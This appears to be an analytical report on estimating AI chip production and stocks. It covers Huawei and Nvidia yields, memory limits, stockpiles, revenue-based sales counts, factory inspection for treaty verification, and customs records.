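In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC's yield on AI chips had risen to about 40%, but CSIS's sources insisted that it was still 20%. CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that work at reduced performance. If a fab started 60,000 Ascend wafers in a year, an accountant would record 360,000 new chips at a 20% yield or 720,000 at 40%. Using 40% when the true yield was 20% would leave a gap in the balance of 360,000 chips that had never existed.

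Nvidia builds spare components into its dies, so a defect usually disables one component and leaves a saleable chip. The share of defect-free dies therefore understates Nvidia's usable output. There is little demand for Huawei's degraded dies, according to CSIS. A shortage could change that, and dies that the fab had logged as rejects might then become chips.

Nvidia can also change a chip's model after manufacture. To comply with the US export rules of 2022, it blew electrical fuses on A100 chips, which slowed their connections to other chips and turned them into A800s. Wafer records alone could not distinguish the two models, so an accountant who keeps a ledger for each model needs a record of each chip's configuration at its final test.

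Without any yield data, an analyst can estimate the yield of one die from that of another made on the same process. If defects fall at random with density D per square centimetre, the chance that a die of area A has none is:

Die yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI applies this formula to a Huawei phone processor of 137 mm². If 70% of these processors work, D is about 0.26, and an 800 mm² die would have a yield of 12%. The same formula gives a yield of about 18% for the 910B's die, close to CSIS's 20%. But CSIS gives a range of 50–70% for SMIC's phone chips, and at 50% the formula predicts a yield of only 3% for the 910B's die. The check is rough because small errors in the small die's yield become large errors in the large die's.

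The number of good dies per wafer depends heavily on die size. Huawei's Ascend 950, its main AI chip for 2026, has two dies of about 400 mm² each. About 143 of these dies fit on a wafer. At the same defect density, 35% would work, giving 50 good dies per wafer, compared with 14 for the older, larger die. An analyst who knew exactly how many wafers SMIC had processed but assumed the wrong chip model would misestimate the number of good dies by a factor of more than three.

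### Memory as a limit and a cross-check

IFP points out that the scarcest input sets the output of finished chips. For most AI chips, the inputs are logic dies, high-bandwidth memory and packaging capacity. The memory sets its own ceiling:

Memory-limited output = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package × packaging yield

Finished output is the lower of the number of chips the wafer supply allows and the number the memory supply allows. The 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, in eight stacks of 16 gigabytes. If SMIC devoted all of its 20,000 wafers a month to the 910C for a year, it could supply dies for 1.44 million finished chips, but the packaging lines would need about 15 million stacks.

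Chinese factories make far fewer memory stacks. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so even the lower figure assumes that no packages fail. With CSIS's packaging yield of 75%, the total falls to about 190,000. Raising SMIC's die yield by ten percentage points would not change that total, because there would be no memory for the extra dies.

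Until 2026, Huawei could rely on foreign memory. The US government announced controls on advanced HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, out of 11.4 million it supplied directly. They put the total stockpile, including stacks from other suppliers, at 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if no package failed.

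By the same method, a smaller batch of about 7 million stacks would give Huawei about 610,000 finished 910Cs if 70% of the packages survived. If the 7 million were rounded up from 6.75 million, the total would be about 590,000. A ten-point error in packaging yield would matter more, shifting the total by almost 90,000.

Memory records are a useful check on wafer records because different companies, often in different countries, keep the two sets. The 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made in early 2026 needed at least 1.5 million memory stacks, at six per chip. If the memory makers' shipments to Nvidia's packagers were much smaller, one of the figures would have to be wrong. But shipments alone do not show which chips were made. Nvidia's B200 uses eight stacks of the same type, so 1.5 million stacks could also have gone into 187,500 B200s.

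Memory records have gaps too. According to Patel and colleagues, some HBM reached China after the controls while attached to non-functional chips, so a record of loose stacks would not have included it. Stacks also differ in height and generation. Epoch AI notes that most of the stockpile cannot be used in the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 for generating AI models' answers, because it needs stacks of at least 24 gigabytes.

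The other version, the 950PR, is a bigger problem for this method because it probably has no HBM at all. Epoch AI infers from its speed and a purported photograph that it uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type of memory. The 950PR performs the first stage of answering a request, processing the user's text, which needs less memory speed. If Epoch AI is right, a cap based on HBM supply would miss half of the Ascends it expects Huawei to make in 2026. LPDDR is also a poor indicator of AI chip production, because phones and laptops use large quantities of it.

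### Stored dies and the calendar

A manufacturer can store finished dies for months or years before packaging them. Wafer output and chip output therefore differ in any period, and an accountant needs a separate ledger for dies:

Dies used = dies in store at the start + good dies made or received − dies in store at the end

Companies acting for Huawei ordered Ascend dies from TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei, and the dies ended up in China. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million of them. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. An earlier SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, treats 2.9 million dies as enough to make 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Those chips would use exactly 2.9 million dies, so the conversion allows for no packaging losses.

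TSMC's records of these wafers would probably give an accurate number of dies and the name of the customer that placed the order, but they would not show that the dies were going to Huawei. In a national balance, the wafers would appear in Taiwan's factory records and the finished chips in China's output a year or two later.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If all the chips other than the 910Cs had one die each, the two years' production contained about 2 million dies. At a packaging yield of 75%, Huawei would have used about 2.6 million. A stockpile of 2.9 million dies would have covered this without any wafers from SMIC. If the stockpile held only 2 million, SMIC must have supplied at least 600,000 dies. Any estimate of SMIC's output based on the number of finished chips therefore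 depends on the size of the stockpile, which is uncertain.

In 2025 memory may have replaced dies as the limit on Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but thought Huawei would lack the memory to finish them all. Huawei could turn the surplus dies into finished chips within months if it received a shipment of memory.

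Memory stockpiles need similar accounts, and errors grow when an analyst subtracts one estimate from another. Epoch AI calculated how many 910Cs Huawei could still make from its old stockpile at the start of 2026. It assumed that 80% of the 13 million memory stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Since late 2024 Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, or about 6.1 million stacks in total. At a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei must have used about 7.6 million stacks to make them. The remaining 2.8 million were enough for 280,000 finished 910Cs. The result would be 150,000 at a yield of 70% and 410,000 at 90%.

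Even without stockpiling, wafers started in one year may not become chips until the next. Epoch AI assumes five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. It takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, which expected CXMT to devote 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and 30,000 at the end of 2026. If the rate rose steadily, CXMT would start about 86,000 HBM wafers from January through July 2026, and wafers started later would not become chips that year. Wafers from the last five months of 2025 would add at most 25,000. Multiplying the year-end rate by 12 instead gives 360,000 wafers for 2026. Epoch AI says its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM fell by a factor of four when it both treated the capacity figures as year-end rates and included the five-month lag.

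### How many chips Huawei makes

The lowest estimate for 2025 came from Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official responsible for export controls. He told a congressional hearing that Huawei's Ascend production capacity that year would be "at or below 200,000", according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*.

*Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (Gulf News, 2025) reports higher figures from Bloomberg's sources. Huawei had told customers it could sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, with about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects. The sources put total output at up to 1 million dies in 2025 and 1.6 million in 2026. The 2026 plan was for 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four. These figures include dies already in stock and depend on Huawei's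 internal yield estimates.

SemiAnalysis's total for 2025 is 805,000 chips, which contain about 1.46 million dies, or about 46% more dies than Bloomberg's upper figure. IFP also compared the two and found a gap of about 50%. The gap is larger for finished 910Cs alone, where SemiAnalysis's 653,000 is more than twice Bloomberg's 300,000.

Epoch AI estimates 800,000 chips in 2025 and a median of 1.5 million in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the think tank Council on Foreign Relations, also uses 800,000 for 2025, but as a deliberately aggressive assumption that it describes as double the highest public estimates.

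| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | at most 200,000 | – | US government assessment of capacity |
| Bloomberg | about 300,000 910Cs; up to 1 million dies | 700,000 chips; 1.6 million dies | people familiar with Huawei's plans; includes stored dies |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 chips | about 300,000 without foreign HBM | model of dies, memory and yields |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips | model of each source of memory |
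| CFR | 800,000 chips | 2 million chips | deliberately aggressive case |

The estimates for 2025 may disagree partly because they count different things. At six chips per wafer, 200,000 910Cs would need about 33,000 SMIC wafers, or 14% of a year's production at 20,000 wafers a month. The US figure is therefore plausible as a count of chips whose dies SMIC made with a small share of its capacity. It looks much too low as a count of all the Ascends that Huawei finished in 2025, including those with TSMC's dies. Patel and colleagues reject the figure partly because SMIC would need only a modest share of its capacity to make more than a million dies.

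Notebookcheck reported that the analysis firm TechInsights dismantled 910Cs and found TSMC dies and Samsung memory inside, which is physical evidence that the stored parts mattered. A teardown shows where the parts in a few chips came from, but not how many such chips exist.

For 2026, Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI look far apart but agree on the part that depends on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI divides its 1.5 million chips into four groups:

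- 750,000 950PRs, probably with non-HBM memory
- 430,000 910Cs, with stockpiled memory that Huawei still had partly because smuggled memory had replaced some of it in 2025
- 240,000 950DTs, with memory from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC
- 80,000 950DTs, with memory smuggled in 2026

The 240,000 is close to the 250,000 to 300,000 that Patel and colleagues derived from domestic memory. They considered LPDDR unsuitable for leading language models and assumed that foreign HBM would run out. The difference between the two totals therefore comes mainly from a new chip design, leftover stock and smuggling, and hardly at all from the output of Chinese HBM factories. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure highly speculative. It derived the figure from unusual increases in two distributors' revenue, which is a problematic kind of evidence.

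Similar totals from these two models are not independent confirmation, because Epoch AI takes some of its main inputs from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI also cites a separate source, a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but this is the company's expectation, and factory output may differ.

Large purchases are another way to check a production estimate. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at one data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If inspectors or journalists confirmed deliveries to a few more buyers of that size by early 2027, Epoch AI's estimate would have to rise, unless many of the chips were made in 2027.

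The accountant's choice of estimate for a year has a large effect on the balance. Using SemiAnalysis's figure of 653,000 910Cs instead of Bloomberg's 300,000 adds 353,000 chips to the book stock. If Bloomberg's figure were correct, those 353,000 chips would appear to be missing. If the accountant used Bloomberg's figure and SemiAnalysis's were correct, 353,000 chips could disappear without producing a positive gap.

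### Inside the factory

With access to the fab's lot logs and test maps, and to the packaging plant's logs, inspectors could replace most of these assumptions with counts. If each die or finished package has an electronic identifier, they can follow individual chips from final test to a data centre and use item accounting for output.

Inspectors can compare companies' records at each handover. The number of dies that leave the fab should match the number that the packaging plant receives, and the memory maker's shipments should match the plant's receipts. Suppose a plant receives 160,000 Ascend dies and 640,000 memory stacks, starts 80,000 packages and finishes 60,000. Inspectors can ask to see the 20,000 rejects. If the plant claimed a yield of 65% instead of the true 75% to hide 8,000 working chips, it would need to show 28,000 rejects. If it mixed the working chips in with the rejects,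 a properly tested random sample of nine would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the working chips had already left the plant, inspectors would find only 20,000 rejects.

Rejected dies are harder to check because there are so many. In CSIS's example, 64 of the 80 dies on each SMIC wafer are not fully functional. If the fab reported 16 good dies per wafer when it really had 18, the reported yield would be only 2.5 percentage points too low. At 20,000 wafers a month, this would hide 40,000 good dies, enough for 15,000 finished 910Cs a month, or 180,000 a year. To catch this, inspectors would have to keep rejected dies until they had tested a sample, or watch the test machines.

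Several proposals would give outsiders this kind of access. The notes to a draft treaty on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book by two leaders of MIRI, suggest monitoring HBM production, logic dies, packaging, testing and server assembly, as well as the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. They describe this as feasible because few companies are involved. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate HBM, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines. According to the notes, inspectors could recognise current AI chips by features such as their large HBM capacity. If monitoring proved infeasible, the notes suggest considering a ban on all new AI chip production, though inspectors would still have to check that factories made only other chips.

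The argument is stronger for Nvidia's supply chain than for Huawei's. SMIC makes Ascend dies without EUV machines, so tracking those machines would not reveal its output. Patel and colleagues describe a growing network of Huawei-linked fabs and shell companies, as well as several Chinese firms that can package memory. If the 950PR has no HBM, a search based on HBM capacity would also miss it. Inspectors would therefore need access to logic fabs and packaging plants even if they already monitored every HBM line.

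A regulator could start with less than full factory records. In 2026 the US government began to consider exports of H200s to China on condition that they did not reduce supplies to American customers. IFP suggests that officials ask TSMC how fully it is using the relevant fabrication and packaging lines, and ask memory makers how much of their production is already booked. An export applicant cannot answer these questions because it sees only its own orders. IFP designed the questions to detect shortages, but exact answers would also let officials compare Nvidia's reported output with its suppliers' records.

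Some errors would remain even with complete access. Wafers and packages are always partway through production when a period ends, so every factory has to use the same cutoff rules. Workshops may repair packages that failed their first test, and the records could then count those packages as both rejects and finished chips. A chip may change model after the fab has logged it. The records would also omit any undeclared fab.

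A more basic objection is that producers make the records themselves, so a rival government may not believe them and, in a crisis, would not have months to check them. Chinese officials might doubt figures from Nvidia and its suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea, which both have close ties to Washington. American officials would have at least as much reason to doubt records from Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, which all answer to the Chinese government and have strong incentives to hide how they get around export controls.

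Intelligence agencies might estimate a rival's stock to within 5% without its cooperation, especially if nobody had yet tried to hide it, though the range of public estimates for Huawei suggests this would be difficult. Even a 5% error could matter in a treaty that required deep cuts. If the accounts omitted 5% of a country's chips and the country destroyed 90% of the rest, 14.5% of the true stock would survive instead of the intended 10%.

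Older records deserve somewhat more trust, particularly those that companies kept for ordinary business before anyone proposed counting chips. TSMC had commercial reasons to log its wafers correctly, and its customers had reasons to complain if deliveries fell short. This reasoning doesn't apply to sales through intermediaries, where the buyer had a motive to lie about the chips' destination.

Inspectors could also check the records by opening randomly chosen finished chips and looking up each die in the fab's log. If 5% of the chips contained dies from undeclared production, 59 teardowns would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The test would fail if the producer kept those chips out of the group inspectors sampled from.

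## Company accounts and sales estimates

Outsiders rarely see a factory's logs, but publicly traded chip companies publish their revenue every quarter. Dividing the revenue from a chip by its average price gives the number sold. Two public datasets from Epoch AI rely heavily on this method. One estimates how many AI chips each maker has sold, and the other which companies own them. A chip accountant could use these datasets to estimate an opening stock or a year's additions.

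### From revenue to chips

Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into compute (mainly chips and servers) and networking (the cables and switches that connect them). Epoch AI starts with the compute revenue and calculates, for each chip model and quarter:

Chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share ÷ average price

The hardware share, 95–99%, excludes software and cloud services. Each chip model's share comes mostly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors about each quarter. Prices come from press reports and analysts.

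The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China, is a simple case because its revenue is known. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter ending April 2025. Epoch AI puts the price that year between $10,000 and $13,000, with a central value of $11,400. That gives:

- $4.6 billion ÷ $13,000 = about 354,000 chips
- $4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 = about 404,000 chips
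- $4.6 billion ÷ $10,000 = 460,000 chips

If there is a 90% chance that the true price lies in this range, sigma is about 8%, or 32,000 chips. Error in the price is mostly systematic, so counting more quarters would not reduce that percentage much.

For most chips, the revenue is uncertain too. In the same quarter, Nvidia said only that its newest generation, Blackwell, made up "nearly 70%" of data-centre compute revenue, which was about $35 billion. Each percentage point was worth about $350 million, or 9,400 chips at $37,200 each. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch AI repeatedly draws each input at random from its range and reports the median and the middle 90% of the results.

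Other makers publish less, so Epoch AI uses a different starting point for each:

| Maker | Starting point | What Epoch AI has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Data-centre compute revenue | Each model's share and price |
| AMD | Data-centre revenue, including ordinary server processors | AI chips' share, then models and prices |
| Google | AI chip revenue of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips | Google's share, and a price built up from production costs and Broadcom's margin |
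| Amazon | Amazon's statement that over 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed" | Older and newer models |
| Huawei | Other analysts' shipment estimates | Which analysts to rely on |
| Cambricon, a Chinese designer | Units sold, from its annual report | How many were small chips for other uses |

The estimates for AMD and Google are sensitive to judgements that nobody outside the companies can check. Epoch AI puts AI chips at 25–40% of AMD's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2025, so the estimate of AI chip revenue varies by a factor of 1.6, even before accounting for uncertainty about chip prices. For Google's seventh-generation TPU, Epoch AI's median price is $12,000, but one research firm estimated $8,000, which would raise the estimated number of chips by half.

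### Checking the counts against company statements

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells outside China. He was counting each of the two dies in a Blackwell package, so the number of packages was 3 million. His figures gave outsiders a rare chance to test the method. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwell packages.

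Epoch AI's estimate of 6.84 million chips is only 2% below Nvidia's 7 million because an overcount of other chips offsets most of a 15% undercount of Blackwells. The ledger for one type of chip can therefore contain large errors even when the total is nearly right. Epoch AI suggests that it may have credited some revenue to the wrong generation or set Blackwell prices too high. In computing power, the estimate is about 7% too low, assuming 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, which is roughly the ratio Epoch AI uses for a data centre in Texas.

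The Hopper figure is also a weaker test of Epoch AI's model than it looks. Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly to take account of Huang's count, which was bound to bring the model closer to that count. Revenue also has to be considered: Huang said the 4 million chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, while Epoch AI attributed about $126 billion to them, which would imply about 5 million chips at Huang's price.

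Amazon's chips were harder to estimate because Amazon keeps them and rents them out. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 2.5 million Trainium2s existed, scaling up from two large data centres it had studied with satellite images. A month later Amazon put the number at 1.4 million. A material balance that started from Epoch AI's estimate would have left 1.1 million chips unaccounted for.

Buyers' accounts can provide another check. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, told US regulators that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. From the increase over the previous year's figures, Epoch AI calculated that each added chip needed about 1,470 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. For 2025, CoreWeave published only its power capacity. Assuming that newer chips would use more power, Epoch AI estimated that the company had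 497,000 chips by the end of the year. At assumed rental prices, they would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

### Totals and ranges

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100e, counting chips from five makers. Epoch's current methodology, which adds Cambricon, gives a total of about 20 million, including more than 10 million sold in 2025.

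According to Epoch AI, most of the 90% intervals in the sales dataset run from about two-thirds of the median to 1.5 times the median. A typical estimate therefore has a standard deviation of roughly 25%, five times the output error assumed for the invented country. Nvidia's figures are the most reliable.

The 20 million figure is already well out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e, in the third quarter of 2026. If 2026 sales are 2.5 times those of 2025, they will add about 25 million H100e, more than all previous years combined.

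### What a sales count misses or blurs

Epoch AI believes that the makers it does not track, such as Meta, Microsoft and Intel, account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Ten percent of 20 million H100e would be 2 million. If the records omitted that many, a large loss could go unnoticed in a single ledger for all chips.

The model also assumes that some minor chips had no sales, so it attributes their revenue to other chips. One analyst expected Nvidia to sell $2–3 billion of its L40, a lower-grade data-centre chip, in 2023. At Epoch AI's H100 price for that year, the model would count this revenue as 65,000 to 98,000 H100s that Nvidia never made.

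Bundled equipment can also distort chip counts estimated from revenue. Nvidia sells many Blackwells in racks of 72, which SemiAnalysis prices at $3.2–3.5 million each. Dividing $3.3 million by $35,000, a plausible price for a single Blackwell, would give 94 chips instead of 72. Nvidia's compute revenue per chip is lower than the rack price suggests, because some of that price counts as networking revenue and other companies build many of the racks. Epoch AI settled on $33,000–42,000 per chip, but calls the width of that range "somewhat unprincipled".

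Sales estimates also miss chips that have been made but not sold. Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. That sum covers more than finished AI chips, so dividing it by a chip price would not give a reliable count. Cambricon, by contrast, reports unit counts. It made 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436, so about 10,000 belong in China's book stock but not in any sales total.

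Nvidia records revenue when it delivers a chip to its immediate customer, which is often a server builder. Epoch AI notes that its figures do not allow for the time it takes to build and deliver the server, and that installation can take weeks or months more. Chips in a server builder's warehouse in Taiwan on 31 December count as sold, and the ownership dataset may already credit them to an American cloud company.

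Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its "fiscal 2025" is mostly calendar 2024. Epoch AI converts Nvidia's fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming that sales are constant within each fiscal quarter. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a quarter's last month would account for about 36% of its sales instead of a third. The error is small, but it can be larger when a new chip model starts shipping late in a quarter.

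Cumulative sales also include chips that have since failed or been scrapped. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips because it considers most chips recent and expects growth to keep old ones a small share of the total. In a national balance, this amounts to assuming zero attrition.

### Billing address and location

Even a perfect sales count does not show where the chips are. Suppose Nvidia invoices a cloud company's purchasing office in Singapore and ships 10,000 chips to a server builder in Taiwan, and the finished servers go to a data centre in Malaysia. A table of revenue by billing country would record the sale of 10,000 chips to Singapore, though none arrived there. An accountant who used the table as an import record would find 10,000 chips missing in Singapore and 10,000 too many in Malaysia.

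Nvidia's revenue by customer headquarters can give a misleading picture of where its chips go. About 20% of its revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, many of them presumably server builders. Nvidia estimated from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data that 76% of its data-centre revenue from these customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The end customer's nationality is also an unreliable guide to where chips are installed, because American cloud companies often build data centres abroad.

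Epoch AI's ownership dataset, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) launched in April, assigns chips to companies, and leaves the question of which country they are in outside its scope. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. It also allows for bulk discounts. If buyers with a share h of the market pay a fraction d less than everyone else, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the average buyer, is:

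(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If large buyers have a half share and get a 10% discount, the adjustment factor is 1.06, so Epoch AI raises their counts by up to 6%. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

About a quarter of Nvidia's computing power remains after Epoch AI subtracts the shares of the owners it can name, so any errors in those shares carry over into the remainder. If the five largest buyers owned 64% of the total instead of the estimated 60%, the remainder would shrink by about a sixth. The remainder also includes the smaller Asian cloud companies and server builders that seem to have supplied most smuggled chips.

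The dataset does not classify chips by country, except that it has a category for companies based in mainland China. Epoch AI puts in this category all Huawei chips, the models that Nvidia and AMD designed for China, and 10–20% of the A100s that Nvidia sold before the first US controls. In *Weekly*, the newsletter chipbriefing quotes Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.16 million H100e for Chinese companies at the end of 2025. Official purchases from Nvidia make up about 400,000 of these, and Huawei's chips for 2024 and 2025 make up about 710,000.

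Epoch AI's category for chips owned by Chinese companies is a reasonable first estimate of China's declared stock, because most of those chips are probably in China. The category includes some chips that are elsewhere. Nvidia sold about 44,000 H20s to a customer outside China for roughly $500 million, and Epoch AI counts them as Chinese because it considers the effect negligible. The category also leaves out smuggled chips, which are in a separate category that users have to switch on. The estimate for those is 300,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Anyone who adds them to China's stock has to subtract them from another country's, because the world total already counts them through Nvidia's revenue from the original sale.

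### Sales counts and factory counts

Accurate counts of chips made and chips sold can differ greatly. At the start of 2026, Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s, and Epoch AI found this consistent with about 1.3 million shipped. On those figures, Nvidia would have made about 2 million H200s, about 50% more than it had sold. An accountant therefore has to add unsold stock to sales before comparing them with production.

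For Amazon's Trainium2, a factory-based count was more accurate than one based on data centres. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million of the chips that year, based on how much packaging capacity Amazon would receive. SemiAnalysis estimated that output in 2025 was about four times that of 2024, which implies that about 275,000 were made in 2024. The total of about 1.4 million matches the figure Amazon announced a year later. The forecast came before Amazon's announcement, so the match is evidence for the factory-based method, although a single forecast can be right by luck.

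Epoch AI's 2025 total for Huawei nearly matches the one from SemiAnalysis's factory model, but the two are not independent, because Epoch AI based its figure of 600,000 910Cs on SemiAnalysis's estimate. The investment firm Bernstein estimated 350,000 910Cs and 350,000 older 910Bs. At Epoch AI's own conversion rates, that is about 390,000 H100 equivalents, below Epoch AI's 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The interval is therefore narrower than the disagreement among analysts, and a standard deviation based on it would be too small.

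Estimates that share sources tend to agree more closely than independent ones, but averaging them hardly improves accuracy. Suppose two estimates of the same output each have an error of 20%. If the errors are independent, the estimates typically differ by about 28%, and their average has an error of 14%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the estimates typically differ by only 9%, but their average still has an error of more than 19%.

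Nvidia's case lies between Amazon's and Huawei's. Its revenue figures come from its own accounts, which do not depend on TSMC's wafer logs or the memory makers' shipment records. However, Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis as one of its sources for Hopper and Blackwell server prices, and analysts who model Nvidia's factory output can see its published revenue and may adjust their models to fit it.

Epoch AI also publishes estimates of the wafers, packaging capacity and memory that AI chips use. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that these build on the sales dataset, so they convert the sales count into other units rather than providing an independent count. They can test the sales count only when compared with separate supply figures, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes using analysts' and industry estimates for this comparison. The memory makers'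 own delivery records would be a stronger test, because their errors would be unrelated to the price of an Nvidia chip.

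## Customs and licence records

Customs records show when goods crossed a border, where they were going and their declared value. Most governments publish monthly totals, which are an obvious source for the import and export terms of a chip balance. However, these totals give dollars and kilograms for broad product groups, and AI chips are spread across several of them. Export licences, a second official source, list the model, quantity and buyer, but they record what an exporter may ship, which can be far more than it actually ships.

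### What a customs entry records

An importer or exporter files a declaration for each shipment. It gives a tariff code, a value, a weight, the country of origin and the declared destination, and often a quantity. The first six digits of the code come from the Harmonized System (HS), which nearly every trading country uses. AI hardware travels under at least four of these codes:

| HS code | What the code covers | AI hardware that may travel under it |
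|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Packaged chips before assembly |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories for computers | Boards that carry chips |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Accelerator cards |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Complete servers |

None of these customs codes covers only AI chips. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* adds up the last three to measure trade in AI hardware. It warns that the total could be too high, because the codes include ordinary computer equipment, or too low, because some AI products fall under other codes.

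The other fields in a customs record are of limited help in identifying and counting chips. An eight-chip H20 server weighs about as much as an eight-chip H100 server, so weight does not identify the model. The country of origin is usually where the last major manufacturing step took place, so a server built in Mexico around Taiwanese chips may count as Mexican. The unit in the quantity field could be a card with one chip, a board with eight or a rack with 72, depending on the declaration. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes 32 racks at an Indonesian company, which a customs entry could correctly record as 32 units rather than about 2,300 chips.

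### From value to chips

Since the quantity is unreliable, analysts usually start from the value:

Chips = declared value × share of the value that is AI hardware ÷ value per chip

The value per chip has to include its share of the value of the board or server that contains it, and it varies widely. In October 2024 a buyer paid Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 H100 baseboards, according to The Wire China. A baseboard holds up to eight chips, so each chip cost $22,500 if every board was full. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* equates $16 billion of H20 orders with 1.3 million chips, or about $12,300 each.

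Prices inside China are much higher. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university's procurement result from October 2026 listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $66,000) each. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that a seller in mainland China asked more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) that month for an eight-chip H200 server, which is at least $112,500 per chip and about three times the price a year earlier.

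At these prices, a customs total of $10 million could represent about 810 H20s, 440 H100s or 90 H200s. Declared values are probably closer to the manufacturer's price than to the street price in Shenzhen, but they can also be unreliable, because branches of one company may sell to each other at internal prices and smugglers have a reason to understate the value.

Small percentage errors in the share and the price combine in the same way as those in factory yields. If each is uncertain by 20%, the number of chips is uncertain by about 28%. As with sales estimates, most of this error is systematic.

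### Mirror statistics

Each international shipment should appear in two sets of records, the exporter's and the importer's. Comparing them is the method of mirror statistics. In theory, a shipment that left one country for another and never arrived would show up as a difference between the two. In practice the two sides rarely agree even when nothing has gone missing, for several reasons:

- **Freight and insurance.** Most countries include these costs in the value of imports and exclude them from exports. AI chips are light for their value, so the effect is small. If the costs come to 1%, a trade of $6 billion would show a difference of $60 million, equal to 2,000 chips at $30,000 each.
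- **Timing.** A shipment that leaves on 30 December may arrive in January and fall into different years.
- **Re-exports.** If goods go from Taiwan to Malaysia through Singapore, Taiwan may record Singapore as the destination while Malaysia records Taiwan as the origin.
- **Free-trade zones.** The exporter records goods entering a zone as exports, but some host countries do not record an import until the goods leave the zone for the domestic market. If the goods go abroad again, the host may never record them as imports.
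- **Chips inside servers.** A chip can leave one country under a chip code and leave the next as part of a server.

Import records under chip customs codes leave out chips that arrive inside other goods. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) estimates that about $50 billion of chips a year enter the United States inside phones, computers and other products. World chip exports came to about $800 billion in 2023, but the United States reported importing only about $40 billion (5%, although the institute prints 3%). American factories make about a tenth of the world's chips by value, while Americans use about a quarter, assuming chip use is proportional to GDP. An accountant who looked only at chip codes would miss accelerators that reached American data centres inside finished servers.

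Both of the institute's trade totals also include chips that cross borders more than once. UN data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, so a chip shipped through Hong Kong to Shenzhen is counted twice in world exports. Many of the chips that the United States imports were made there as dies, packaged in Malaysia or Mexico and sent back. If a balance assigns output to the country that packages the chip, these chips are American imports, and counting their dies as American output too would add them to the book stock twice.

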